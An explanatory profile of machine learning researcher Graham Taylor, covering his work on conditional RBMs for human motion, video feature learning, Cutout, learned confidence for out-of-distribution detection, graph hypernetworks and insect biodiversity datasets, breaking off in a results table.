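# Graham Taylor: from Hinton's Toronto lab to Guelph, the Vector Institute and CARE-AI

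## Doctorate in Toronto and postdoctoral work in New York: neural networks that model motion

Graham W. Taylor is a Canadian machine learning researcher, a professor of engineering at the University of Guelph in Ontario and a faculty member of the Vector Institute, a non-profit AI research institute in Toronto. He holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research appointment under Canada's national AI strategy. *Graham Taylor*, a profile by CIFAR, the research organisation that runs the chairs, lists generative modelling and learning with less labelled data among his interests. Both interests date from his doctorate at the University of Toronto, when he trained neural networks to reproduce the way people walk and run.

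A neural network is a program made of many simple, connected units. Each unit multiplies every signal it receives by the strength (the weight) of its connection, adds up the products, and passes on a result. A training procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network does well on a set of examples. Often each example comes with the correct answer, usually supplied by a person, such as a photograph with the word "cat". These are called labelled data, and in the mid-2000s the need for them held the field back. Taylor, Hinton and Roweis (2011) explained in *Two Distributed-State Models For Generating High-Dimensional Time Series* that backpropagation, the standard method for working out how much each weight contributed to an error, required large amounts of labelled data and tended to settle on poor solutions in networks with many layers.

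A generative model can do without labels. It learns the pattern of its training data well enough to produce new examples of it. Taylor's starting point was a generative network called the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), which has two layers. The visible units hold the data, and the hidden units, each either on or off, stand for features of the data. Connections run between the layers and never within one. The network gives every joint setting of visible units v and hidden units h an energy E, and low energy means high probability:

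p(v, h) = exp(−E(v, h)) / Z

The constant Z is a sum over every possible setting of the network, and there are far too many settings to add up. The restriction on the connections partly makes up for this, because once the visible units hold a piece of data, no hidden unit depends on any other, and a computer can work out all of them in a single step. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Boltzmann Machines*, Hinton (2024) recalled that the older, unrestricted machines were "just much too slow".

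### The thesis and the problem of time

Taylor took his first two degrees at the University of Waterloo, according to the University of Guelph's *Prof Designs Computers to Think Like Humans* (2013), and then went to Toronto, where Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Roweis supervised his PhD. The title of his thesis, Taylor (2009), *Composable, Distributed-state Models for High-dimensional Time Series*, summarizes the work in technical terms. A time series is a sequence of measurements, and it is high-dimensional if it records many numbers at each moment. A model has a distributed state if many hidden units each carry part of the description, and it is composable if copies of it can be stacked to form a deeper network.

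The measurements came mostly from motion capture, in which cameras track markers on a moving body and software converts their positions into joint angles. Motion capture was partly a convenient choice because people are very good at noticing when a walk looks wrong, so anyone can judge such a model's output by watching it.

Existing methods had trouble with this kind of data. A hidden Markov model, then a standard tool for speech, summarizes the past as one state from a fixed list, so it needs 2ᴺ states to remember N bits. Remembering thirty bits would take more than a billion states, whereas thirty on-or-off hidden units can hold the same amount. Linear dynamical systems have a richer state, but they cannot represent abrupt effects such as a foot meeting the ground.

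### The conditional RBM

Taylor, Hinton and Roweis proposed a modified RBM as the remedy in *Modeling Human Motion Using Binary Latent Variables* (2006). Its visible units hold one frame of motion, which consists of the joint angles and the movement and orientation of the base of the spine. Each frame had 62 numbers in one dataset and 49 in the other. Because angles vary continuously, the visible units take real values with some random noise, while the hidden units stay binary.

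An ordinary RBM treats each frame as if it stood alone. The 2006 model brings in the past through the biases, the constants that make a unit more or less inclined to switch on whatever its other input. At every step the last three frames shift the biases of both layers. Connections from the old frames to the current visible units handle smooth, short-term continuation, which leaves the hidden units free to capture structure of a less simple kind. Since the past conditions everything the network does, the model is called a conditional RBM. The probability that hidden unit j switches on is

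p(hⱼ = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−xⱼ)), with xⱼ = bⱼ + Σₖ Bₖⱼuₖ + Σᵢ Wᵢⱼvᵢ

Here bⱼ is the unit's fixed bias, the uₖ are all the numbers in the three past frames, the vᵢ are those in the present frame, and B and W are learned weights. The unit switches on with probability 0.5 when its total input is 0, about 0.88 when it is 2, and about 0.12 when it is −2.

Exact training would require Z, so Taylor and his supervisors used a shortcut of Hinton's, contrastive divergence. The procedure takes a real frame with its three predecessors, computes the probabilities of the hidden units and switches each on or off at random accordingly. From those hidden states it then computes a reconstruction of the frame, and from the reconstruction it computes the hidden units once more. Each weight between the layers changes in proportion to a difference of two averages:

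ΔWᵢⱼ ∝ ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩reconstruction

Training strengthens the connection between a joint angle and a hidden unit if the two are more strongly correlated in real motion than in the network's reconstruction of it, and weakens the connection if they are less so. This method is approximate but takes little compute. Earlier frames serve as fixed input, so the network can also be trained on short windows of motion in any order.

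In the first experiment, Taylor and colleagues trained a model with 200 hidden units on 23 sequences of walking and 10 of jogging by one person, a total of 2,813 frames, from a public database at Carnegie Mellon University. Given a few starting frames, the trained model generated new motion, either walking or running depending on those frames. It never switched between the two because the training data contained no transitions. When the researchers used recordings that included transitions and added a second conditional RBM on top of the first, the model switched between running and jogging by itself. Adding a little random noise to the hidden biases also produced occasional switches, even without transitions in the training data.

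Motion capture often loses markers when a limb blocks the camera's view, and the same model can fill in the missing data. The procedure holds the known angles fixed and updates the hidden units and the missing angles in turn until they are consistent with each other. To test this, the team erased the left leg from the second half of a walking sequence that the model had not seen. The model's error was 8.78, against 11.68 for a method that copies the missing values from the most similar training frame. With the whole upper body missing, the model's error was 20.52, against 22.20 for the copying method. The improvement was clear for the leg but small for the upper body, and the test used only one sequence and a baseline that is easy to beat.

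### Blending styles of walking

The conditional RBM could produce several kinds of motion, but an animator had no good way to choose among them. The obvious solution, adding style labels as further input to the hidden units, worked badly for changing style midway because the recent frames gave a far stronger signal than the label. For example, a model halfway through generating a drunken walk tended to continue it even when the label changed.

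Taylor and Hinton (2009), in *Factored Conditional Restricted Boltzmann Machines for Modeling Motion Style*, therefore let the style change the weights. In their model, each connection joins a visible unit, a hidden unit and a style unit, and the style unit multiplies the effect of the other two on each other. With a separate weight for every triple, a network with 60 visible, 600 hidden and 10 style units would need 60 × 600 × 10 = 360,000 weights. To reduce this number, Taylor and Hinton replaced the triples with a set of intermediate nodes, or factors, and connected each factor to every unit by an ordinary weight. With 200 factors, the network needs 200 × (60 + 600 + 10) = 134,000 weights. If the number of units in each layer and the number of factors all double, the first count grows eightfold and the second only fourfold, so the reduction is greater in larger networks.

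The training data were ten walks by one performer, with labels such as "cat", "chicken", "dinosaur", "drunk" and "old-man". An ordinary conditional RBM with 1,200 hidden units reproduced nine of the ten styles but failed on the old man, whose movements are subtle. A two-layer version reproduced all ten, as did the factored model with a single layer of 600 hidden units. The factored model also had the new ability to change the walk smoothly from one style to another as Taylor and Hinton gradually shifted the label over 200 frames. It could mix two styles as well, though the results looked more natural at 80 to 20 than in more equal proportions. In another experiment, the controls were walking speed and stride length, and the model could go somewhat beyond the values in its training data.

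Most of this evidence consists of videos. For a numerical test, Taylor and Hinton used recordings of seven kinds of walking at three speeds, left out one combination at a time and had the models predict the missing motion. A factored model with 110,445 parameters did as well as a standard one with 201,795. Giving a model the style label improved its predictions further ahead, where a model without the label drifted towards a different walk. All of this relied on people labelling the styles beforehand, and Taylor and Hinton wrote that they thought it more interesting to have a model discover styles unaided.

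### Bouncing balls and pigeons

Two of Taylor's co-authors from these years, Ilya Sutskever and Matthew Zeiler, worked on the same family of models. Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, was also in Hinton's lab. The conditional RBM sees only a fixed number of past frames. Connecting the hidden units of one moment to those of the next can give it a longer memory, but this had made it extremely hard to infer the hidden states exactly. In *The Recurrent Temporal Restricted Boltzmann Machine*, Sutskever, Hinton and Taylor removed this difficulty with a small change. Each step passes on the probabilities of the hidden units instead of their random on-or-off states, so the hidden states can be calculated directly from the data.

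Sutskever and colleagues compared the new model with the older one on artificial videos, 30 by 30 pixels, of three balls bouncing in a box. The older model's balls moved at random, while the new model's kept a steadier direction, and the prediction error per pixel fell from 0.04 to 0.007. On human motion the improvement was much smaller, from 0.47 to 0.42. They also noted that neither model in the comparison had direct access to several past frames, and that the extra connections bring little benefit to a model that does, such as Taylor's conditional RBM.

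Zeiler, Taylor and colleagues applied the conditional RBM to birds in *Modeling pigeon behaviour using a Conditional Restricted Boltzmann Machine*. Psychologists had used a computer-animated pigeon to study courtship, and the team wanted to drive such an animation with a learned model. A walking pigeon thrusts its head forward, then holds it almost still while its body catches up. During a hold, the head's path varied by 0.58 millimetres in the real recordings, 3.58 in the two-layer network's output and 11.54 in the output of a linear model that predicts each frame as a weighted sum of the previous twelve. The network reproduced the bobbing imperfectly, but far better than the linear model did.

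The models ranked differently at filling in lost markers on the feet. For a single step ahead, the linear model had an average error of 2.68 millimetres, compared with 5.61 for the best conditional RBM and 63.73 for copying from the most similar training frame, the 2006 baseline. Short-term motion is smooth enough that a linear rule predicts it very well, and the argument for the more complicated network depends on its ability to generate longer stretches of behaviour.

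### New York: from joint angles to video

After his doctorate, Taylor spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at New York University with Chris Bregler, Rob Fergus and Yann LeCun. His work there dealt with learning useful features from the pixels of a video, rather than from tidy, already extracted data such as joint angles.

LeCun helped pioneer the convolutional network, which applies the same small learned filters across a whole image or video. For each colour channel, a unit connected to every pixel of a 100-by-100 image needs 10,000 weights, while a filter of 7 by 7 pixels needs 49. The fully connected unit also can't apply what it learns about one corner of the image to another. A convolutional network slides each filter over the image and records how strongly each place matches, which gives a map of where the pattern occurs. Later layers apply further filters to these maps, usually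 with steps in between that shrink them.

In *Convolutional Learning of Spatio-Temporal Features* (2010), Taylor, Fergus and colleagues combined this design with the gated RBM, which is closely related to the factored model that Roland Memisevic and Hinton had devised for pairs of images. The gated RBM models the next frame given the current one. Its hidden units multiply the connections between the two frames, so they learn to represent how the picture changes. Convolutional filters made this possible for whole frames.

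*Action Recognition in Video*, a project page from LeCun's laboratory, CBLL, describes a system the group built to recognise actions using these features. For Hollywood2, a collection of film clips, the gated RBM formed the first layer, and a second layer combined its features into larger ones. The system then kept each feature's strongest response over time and passed the results to a conventional classifier, the only part that needed labels. For KTH, a set of simple staged actions such as walking and boxing, the layers after the first were convolutional and spanned both time and space. Taylor and colleagues reported results competitive with other methods on both datasets. However, training on Hollywood2 took two to three days, while a competing method that also learned its features from video soon needed only an hour or two.

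By then Zeiler had also moved to New York. *Deconvolutional Networks* (Zeiler, Krishnan, Taylor and Fergus, 2010) reversed the convolutional network, which computes features from an image. The new network searches for feature maps that rebuild the image when it applies its filters to them and adds up the results. Many sets of maps could do this, so training also penalises active features, which forces the network to use as few as possible for each image. Trained on unlabelled photographs of fruit and vegetables, or of city streets, the network learned edges in its first layer, corners and curves in its second, and boxes and parallel lines in its third. An existing method that treated the image as separate small patches found only larger edges at its second level. *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning* (Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus, 2011) extended the approach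 to a fourth layer, whose features corresponded to parts of objects and to whole objects.

For one project, Taylor and his collaborators trained a system on images of people in matching poses. The images came from fans of the Dutch group C-Mon & Kypski, which had asked them to copy the poses in a music video with their webcams, one frame each. The band let the researchers use the resulting collection of more than 25,000 images, Taylor told the University of Guelph. The fans had in effect labelled the images by imitating a given frame. Taylor left for Guelph in 2012.

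### What replaced these models

RBMs went out of use within a few years. Hinton recounted that between 2006 and 2011 several laboratories used stacks of them to give deep networks good starting weights, which backpropagation then refined. Once this showed that deep networks could work, researchers found simpler ways to start the training. He called RBMs "historical enzymes" because they made a transition possible and were not needed afterwards.

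Recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from step to step and learn by backpropagation alone, at first succeeded the conditional RBM as models of sequences. In the tutorial *Learning Representations of Sequences with Applications to Motion Capture and Video Analysis*, Taylor (2012) already reported a new method that could train such networks on problems where earlier attempts had failed. He objected that they predicted only the average next frame, which is a poor guess when a person is equally likely to turn left or right. Later generative models, including the transformers and diffusion models that now produce human motion, avoid this problem by representing a range of possible continuations, as the conditional RBM did. In video recognition, convolutional networks trained on labelled clips took over. For a time, the best of them received a measured map of how each pixel moves, the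 kind of information that the gated RBM was meant to learn for itself.

Learning first from unlabelled data and then from labels has outlived the RBM and is now the usual way to train large models, though that idea belonged to Hinton's circle as a whole. The deconvolutional network turned out to have a second use, which its inventors had not originally intended. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus ran it backwards from the inner layers of an ordinary convolutional network to see which patterns in an image had activated them. What they saw led them to a design that beat the leading image classifier of the day.

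## Guelph appointments, honours and the methods developed with his students

Taylor joined Guelph's School of Engineering as an assistant professor in 2012. He became an associate professor and a member of the new Vector Institute in 2017, and a full professor in 2021. From 2018 to 2019 he was also a visiting faculty member in Montreal at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research laboratories. These dates come from Taylor's academic home page. He leads Guelph's Machine Learning Research Group and, according to the Vector Institute, has trained more than 90 students and staff members on AI projects.

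### Chairs and honours

CIFAR renewed Taylor's Canada CIFAR AI Chair in 2023. The chairs are part of the national AI strategy, now called "AI for All", which Canada launched in 2017 and assigned CIFAR to run. They help the country attract and keep leading researchers. Each chair provides long-term funding for a researcher's own programme and for training students, according to McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*. The strategy also supports three research institutes, Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and Vector in Toronto.

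Before he received the chair, Taylor was one of the first 18 CIFAR Azrieli Global Scholars, named in 2016, according to his biography at Creative Destruction Lab, a start-up programme that he advises. The award ran for two years. CIFAR placed him in Learning in Machines & Brains, the research programme that Hinton had started in 2004, when neural networks were out of fashion.

Taylor also holds a Canada Research Chair, part of an older federal programme that covers every academic field. His is a Tier 2 chair, for researchers still establishing themselves, and the University of Guelph (2022) lists his first term as September 2018 to August 2023. He received an award for outstanding service from Vector in 2021 and the Arthur C. Stern Distinguished Paper Award from the Air & Waste Management Association in 2024.

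Taylor was named one of Canada's Top 40 Under 40, an award for young leaders in any field, almost certainly in 2018. The award programme's page, *Dr. Graham Taylor*, lists him as a 2018 honoree, as do CIFAR and Taylor himself, but Vector gives the year as 2019.

The date of the AI chair is less clear, because CIFAR gives 2017 and Taylor gives 2019. The Top 40 page, written in 2018, lists his other positions, including the research chair that began that September, but no AI chair. A biography from his time at Google Brain, by Next Canada, the non-profit behind the NextAI start-up programme, does include it. Together, these suggest that the appointment became public in late 2018 or in 2019. CIFAR's date may be the formal start of the funding, since the strategy began and Taylor joined Vector in 2017.

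### Kindred

Taylor co-founded the robotics company Kindred and helped set up the team that built SORT, its warehouse robot arm that picks up and sorts goods. Before the pandemic, SORT handled only clothing. Interest in using it for groceries grew when shops wanted fewer people touching food. MIT Technology Review ranked Kindred 29th on its 2017 list of the world's smartest companies.

McReavy and Kidson (2022) reported in *Data Science* that SORT worked by itself more than 90 per cent of the time. When it could not handle a situation, a human "robot pilot" took over, and the system used data from the intervention to improve. Ocado, the British online grocery company, bought Kindred in November 2020, and Kindred's teams in Toronto and San Francisco went on to do research and development for Ocado.

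### Three students

Terrance DeVries earned a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering at Guelph in 2016 and a PhD there in 2021. A profile of Taylor's group, the University of Guelph's *Of Minds And Machines* (2018), describes him as a master's student working on algorithms that "know what they know". By 2021 he and Taylor had written a paper with Miguel Angel Bautista and others on generating three-dimensional scenes. DeVries then joined the founding team of Luma, a start-up that at the time worked on realistic 3D capture, according to the University of Guelph's *Engineering Grad Pioneering Machine Learning Research* (2022).

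The same profile describes Angus Galloway, then a master's student testing AI systems for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, who had tried to predict brain seizures in an undergraduate project. Mitacs, a Canadian organisation that funds research with companies, lists a project by Taylor and Galloway with Borealis AI, the Royal Bank of Canada's research laboratory. The project was about how tiny changes to an image can make a convolutional network give a wrong answer, often with high confidence. Galloway and Taylor's later papers include one from 2022 on predicting how well a network will do on new data.

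Boris Knyazev was a PhD student at Guelph from 2017 to 2022, with Taylor as his adviser, according to his CV. His thesis was about learning from graphs, meaning sets of points joined by lines. He moved to Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal and in 2025 became an adjunct professor at the Université de Montréal. Mila's *Boris Knyazev* page also lists him at Weight Space Labs, whose name refers to the field that his best-known work with Taylor helped develop.

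### Cutout

A large network can fit its training images so closely that it does poorly on new ones, a problem known as overfitting. More labelled images would help, but a cheaper remedy is data augmentation, which makes altered copies of existing images, for example by flipping or cropping them. In *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, DeVries and Taylor (2017) added a very simple alteration, hiding a random square of each image.

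Every time an image comes up in training, the program picks a pixel at random and blanks out a square centred on it. The label stays the same, so the network has to recognise a dog even when the square covers its head. This discourages it from relying on one or two features. An older method, dropout, switches off random units inside the network, but it has little effect in convolutional layers because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. A square removed from the input is also missing from every later layer.

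DeVries and Taylor first recorded which parts of an image produced the strongest responses in the network, often a head or a wheel, and hid those parts the next time the network saw the image. Hiding random squares worked just as well, so they dropped the targeted version. They also found that the square had to be allowed to extend past the edge of the image, which they attributed to the network's need to see some images almost whole. Leaving half the images untouched had a similar effect.

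They tested Cutout on four collections of small images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain photographs in 10 and 100 categories, SVHN contains house numbers, and STL-10 has larger photographs but only 5,000 labelled for training. Shake-shake was then the best method on the two CIFAR collections.

| Dataset | Network | Side of square (pixels) | Error without Cutout | Error with Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
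| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 16 | 4.72% | 3.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | Shake-shake | 16 | 2.86% | 2.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Shake-shake | 8 | 15.85% | 15.20% |
| SVHN | WideResNet | 20 | 1.60% | 1.30% |
| STL-10 | WideResNet | 32 | 14.21% | 12.74% |

The shake-shake and SVHN results set new records, but by small margins. The improvement of 0.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 amounts to 30 of the 10,000 test images. The largest gain in the table is on STL-10, where labelled images were scarcest. Cutout adds almost no training time, because the CPU can blank out the squares while the GPU trains the network.

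The main difficulty with Cutout is that each new dataset needs its own search for the right size of square. Accuracy rises with the size of the square up to a point and then falls, eventually below that of a network trained without Cutout. On CIFAR-100, which includes five kinds of tree, the best square was half as wide as on CIFAR-10, presumably because small details matter more for telling an oak from a maple.

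Another group published a very similar method, random erasing, in the same month, and it became commonly used in training image classifiers. CutMix, from 2019, fills the hole with a piece of another training image and mixes the two labels in proportion to the areas, so that no part of the input is wasted.

### Learned confidence

An image classifier gives each category a probability, and the probabilities always add up to one, so a network trained on house numbers will label a photograph of a kitchen as a digit, sometimes with high confidence. Detecting inputs unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution detection. In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) presented it partly as a problem of AI safety, the research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, because a system that fails in this way gives no warning.

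People can't label an image with how confident a network should be in its answer. DeVries and Taylor addressed this problem with an analogy to an exam in which students may ask for hints but lose a few marks for each one. A sensible student asks only when unsure, so the number of hints indicates how unsure the student was.

In the network, a second output next to the usual class probabilities gives a confidence c between 0 and 1. During training, the program blends the network's probability pᵢ for each class i with the correct answer yᵢ, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

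pᵢ′ = c·pᵢ + (1 − c)·yᵢ

Suppose the network gives the true class a probability of 0.2 and its confidence is 0.5. The blended probability is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. Training then minimises a loss with two parts, the usual penalty for a wrong answer and a charge for the hint:

L = −log(p′ for the true class) − λ·log(c)

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty for taking a hint. At λ = 1, the hint in this example lowers the first part of the loss from 1.61 to 0.51 and adds a penalty of 0.69, so the total falls from 1.61 to 1.20. If the network had already given the true class 0.9, the same hint would raise the total from 0.11 to 0.74. Low confidence reduces the total only where the network is likely to be wrong, so training pushes c down in those cases. After training, the network gets no more hints, and the system flags any input whose c falls below a threshold.

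The simple version did not work reliably. Confidence tended to drift up to 1 for every image, so DeVries and Taylor set a budget for hints and adjusted λ continually to keep the network near it. Some networks relied on the hints instead of learning difficult distinctions, and giving hints only half the time fixed this. Large networks also learned to classify every training image correctly, which left no mistakes to learn confidence from, so DeVries and Taylor used Cutout and other augmentation to keep some images difficult.

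DeVries and Taylor trained three kinds of network on SVHN or CIFAR-10 and mixed the test images with photographs from other collections. They set the threshold so that the system accepted 95 per cent of the familiar images, then counted how many unfamiliar ones it wrongly accepted. The baseline method measures confidence by the highest class probability. ODIN, a stronger method, also rescales the probabilities and alters each image slightly to make the predicted class more likely, which affects familiar images more. DeVries and Taylor added a similar alteration to their own method for the comparison with ODIN.

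| Familiar images | Network | Baseline | Learned confidence | ODIN | Learned confidence with nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | DenseNet | 12.2% | 4.2% | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| SVHN | WideResNet | 15.7% | 5.3% | 13.4% | 5.2% |
| SVHN | VGG13 | 14.2% | 4.3% | 7.3% | 4.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 40.9% | 28.9% | 7.8% | 16.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 36.1% | 23.3% | 25.0% | 18.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG13 | 41.6% | 19.2% | 20.2% | 11.2% |

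Learned confidence beat the baseline every time and ODIN in five cases out of six. In the sixth, DenseNet on CIFAR-10, it accepted twice as many unfamiliar images as ODIN. Even in the best result on CIFAR-10, the system accepted about one unfamiliar image in nine, which would be too many for a medical device. The comparison with ODIN was also easier than real use, because DeVries and Taylor tuned the nudge for both methods on samples of the unfamiliar images.

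A deployed system has no such samples. DeVries and Taylor proposed setting the threshold with familiar images that the network misclassifies. For two of the three networks trained on CIFAR-10, their method still outperformed the baseline. With the third, DenseNet, it did slightly worse.

Researchers still use the method as a point of comparison, for instance in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025). Taylor also kept working on the problem. In 2023 he and Kevin Kasa tested how conformal prediction performs when new images differ from the ones used to set it up. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and adjusts the size of the set so that it contains the right answer as often as the user requires. Taylor told McReavy and Kidson that AI systems should recognise when they are uncertain and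 hand control back to people, much as SORT did with its pilots.

### Parameter prediction

Training usually starts from random weights and improves them over many passes through the data, and each new network design has to repeat the whole process. Knyazev wanted to know whether a network could learn from the training of other networks and produce the weights directly. He worked on this with Michal Drozdzal and Adriana Romero-Soriano during a 2020 internship at Facebook's Montreal laboratory, and the three published *Parameter Prediction for Unseen Deep Architectures* with Taylor in 2021.

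A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. Early hypernetworks each worked for only one design. Graph hypernetworks, which other researchers had introduced a few years before, can handle designs they were not trained on. The 2021 model, GHN-2, is an improved version. It treats the design as a graph in which each point is an operation, such as a convolution, and the lines show where the data go next. Each point starts with a list of numbers that encodes its operation. The hypernetwork goes through the graph forwards and backwards, updating each list from those of its neighbours, so that the list reflects the operation's place in the whole design. A decoder then turns each list into a block of about a million weights, which the program cuts down or repeats to fit the layer.

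To train it, the team generated a million different designs, a dataset they called DeepNets-1M. At each step the hypernetwork H predicts weights for a few designs, those networks classify a batch of images, and backpropagation carries their errors back to the hypernetwork's own weights θ. Over M designs fₐ and N images xⱼ with labels yⱼ, it minimises the average loss

(1/NM) Σⱼ Σₐ L( fₐ(xⱼ; H(fₐ; θ)), yⱼ )

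Only θ changes. The networks that classify the images never undergo any training of their own.

The trained hypernetwork can predict the weights for a new design in less than a second. It predicted all 24 million weights of ResNet-50, a widely used network that was not among the training designs, and the resulting network classified about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The smaller ResNet18 in the Cutout experiments reached about 95 per cent after ordinary training. On ImageNet, a much harder dataset with 1,000 categories, the best predicted networks had the right category among their top five guesses almost half the time. Predictions for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and for a vision transformer, were poor.

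Taylor said in the University of Guelph's article *U of G Engineers Share Benefits of Machine Learning Advance* (2022) that the method could do in a second what had taken hours or days. It is that fast, but its results are less accurate than those of the slower process. Knyazev said in the same article that the method needed more research before practical use. He wanted it to work because he thought it unfair that only some people could afford to train big models.

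Knyazev, Hwang and Lacoste-Julien (2023) wrote in *Can We Scale Transformers to Predict Parameters of Diverse ImageNet Models?* that GHN-2's imperfect weights had often failed to improve on a random start for ordinary training. Training GHN-2 on ImageNet also took 11.5 days on four graphics chips, against about 0.4 days for a ResNet-50, so the hypernetwork saves time overall only if many people use it.

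Their successor, GHN-3, which Taylor did not work on, replaced the slow step-by-step passage through the graph with a transformer that updates all the points at once. Its largest version has 654 million weights, compared with 2.3 million in GHN-2, yet took under five days to train on eight chips. Starting from its predicted weights sped up the training of many ImageNet networks, but weights from long ordinary training were generally still better than the predicted ones.

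Most people who want a head start on training now download a trained network, which gives them better weights than predicted ones as long as they accept its design. Predicting weights is more useful when the design is still undecided. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes how graph hypernetworks can speed up the automatic search for new designs, because a program can judge each candidate by its predicted weights without training it. *Starting Positions Matter* (2025) considers them as a way to prepare networks for quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to run the network on cheaper hardware. *Universal Hypernetworks for Arbitrary Models* (2026) goes further than GHN-2 by using one generator for different kinds of network and different tasks.

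## Identifying species from images and DNA

Many of Taylor's recent papers are about insects and fungi, where labels are even scarcer than in most of his earlier work. *A multi-modal dataset for insect biodiversity with imagery and DNA* (Orsholm, Quinto and colleagues, 2025) reports that biologists have described more than a million insect species and that an estimated four million more are unknown. Many insect populations are declining quickly, and there are too few experts to identify everything a large survey collects. Some species look so alike that even an expert can't tell them apart by eye.

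DNA can often separate them. A DNA barcode is a short, standard stretch of DNA that varies little within a species and differs clearly between species. In animals it has 658 letters and comes from the COI gene, while fungal biologists use a different stretch, ITS. Paul Hebert, whose Centre for Biodiversity Genomics at Guelph supplies much of the data for this work, introduced the method with colleagues in 2003. A barcode can't provide a name for a species that nobody has described, but software can group nearly identical barcodes into clusters. Each cluster has a Barcode Index Number (BIN), and researchers often count BINs instead of species.

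### The BIOSCAN datasets

The International Barcode of Life Consortium runs BIOSCAN, an international project, from Guelph. According to *Machine Learning Challenges of Biological Factors in Insect Image Data* (2022), the plan was to collect at least 10 million specimens, obtain barcodes for two million species and monitor 2,000 sites over time. This would produce more than 1.5 million photographs a year, each needing an identification.

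Orsholm and colleagues described how the centre handled 45 samples from Sweden and Finland. The insects came from Malaise traps, tent-like structures that direct flying insects into a bottle of preservative. Staff put each small specimen into its own well on a plate and photographed it with a digital microscope. They took one leg for DNA from each specimen longer than about 5 millimetres, and pinned and photographed the rest of the insect. Then they sequenced the barcodes. The photographs in BIOSCAN's collection were taken with the same model of microscope.

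Gharaee, Gong and colleagues (2023) presented the first big dataset, BIOSCAN-1M, in *A Step Towards Worldwide Biodiversity Assessment*. It contains only insects, from three countries. Gharaee, Lowe and colleagues followed it in 2024 with *BIOSCAN-5M*, which includes other arthropods and more countries and also records each specimen's size and where it was collected.

| | BIOSCAN-1M | BIOSCAN-5M |
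|---|---|---|
| Specimens | 1,128,313 | 5,150,850 |
| With a family label | 98.6% | 95.8% |
| With a genus label | 22.5% | 23.8% |
| With a species label | 7.5% | 9.2% |

Between 15 and 20 staff members at the centre labelled the first dataset. Most specimens have no species name because someone has to examine each one, either in a photograph or directly, which takes too long.

Taylor was one of four joint senior authors of both papers. The others were Dirk Steinke of the Centre for Biodiversity Genomics, Angel Chang, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, and Paul Fieguth of the University of Waterloo. Scott Lowe of the Vector Institute and Joakim Bruslund Haurum of Aalborg University worked on both datasets, and Lila Kari of Waterloo worked on the second. Much of the funding came from the Canadian government's New Frontiers in Research Fund, and the Walder Foundation helped pay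 for collecting the data.

Traps catch some groups far more often than others. The largest order in BIOSCAN-5M has 3,675,317 specimens, over 70 per cent of the total, and the smallest has one. A classifier can therefore do well on average and still fail on rare groups. On BIOSCAN-1M, the best image classifier for fly families identified 97.7 per cent of validation images correctly, but its accuracy was only 91.5 per cent when every family counted equally. For insect orders, the figures were 99.6 and 87.4 per cent. Gharaee and colleagues examined the mistakes of a classifier trained on a small part of the data and found that 57 per cent involved poor photographs. In 16 per cent, the classifier had assigned some other insect to the flies, the most common order.

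### BarcodeBERT

BarcodeBERT, which Pablo Millan Arias developed with Taylor, Kari, Chang, Lowe and others, learns from barcodes that nobody has identified. It adapts BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. *BarcodeMAE+* (Safari, Millan Arias and colleagues, 2026), which extends the method, describes the procedure. A program cuts each barcode into "words" of six letters (4⁶ = 4,096 possible words) and replaces half of them with a placeholder. For each placeholder, a transformer uses the words on both sides to give every possible word a probability, and training raises the probability of the right one. Since one extra letter at the start would change every later word, the program begins cutting at a slightly different point each time.

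After training, the network turns any barcode into a list of numbers called an embedding. Related species tend to have similar embeddings. To identify a specimen, a program finds the labelled barcode with the most similar embedding. This can give the right genus even when the species is new.

In 2024, Gharaee and colleagues retrained BarcodeBERT on the larger BIOSCAN-5M dataset and compared it with BLAST, a standard program that searches a library for the most similar known sequence. For species with labelled examples, BLAST was right 99.78 per cent of the time and the retrained network 99.28 per cent. For species without labelled examples, the task was to identify the genus. The larger dataset raised the network's accuracy on this task from 23.2 to 47.0 per cent, but BLAST reached 58.7 per cent.

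### CLIBD

Barcoding every specimen is slow and costly, so a system that could identify insects from photographs alone would be useful. CLIBD, by ZeMing Gong, Chang, Taylor, Lowe, Haurum and others, uses DNA during training to improve what a network learns from images. Its separate networks for photographs, barcodes and names all produce embeddings in the same space. Specimens with incomplete names, such as a family without a genus or species, are still useful.

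Training brings the embeddings of the same specimen together and pushes those of different specimens apart. For one photograph, the program measures its similarity sₖ to each barcode k in a batch and converts the similarities into probabilities:

p(true match) = exp(s_true/τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Suppose the right barcode has a similarity of 0.9 and two wrong ones have 0.2 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, the three exponentials are about 6.05, 1.49 and 1.22, so the right barcode has a probability of 6.05/8.76, or about 0.69. The loss is −log(0.69), about 0.37. Training lowers the loss by raising the first similarity and reducing the other two, and does the same for the other pairings, such as photographs and names.

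Gharaee and colleagues trained CLIBD on BIOSCAN-5M and measured how often it found the right species, with every species counting equally.

| Query | Labelled references | Seen species, before alignment | Unseen species, before | Seen species, after | Unseen species, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | DNA | 84.6% | 75.6% | 98.0% | 95.9% |
| Photograph | Photographs | 24.2% | 12.6% | 76.0% | 60.1% |
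| Photograph | DNA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 51.1% | 12.7% |

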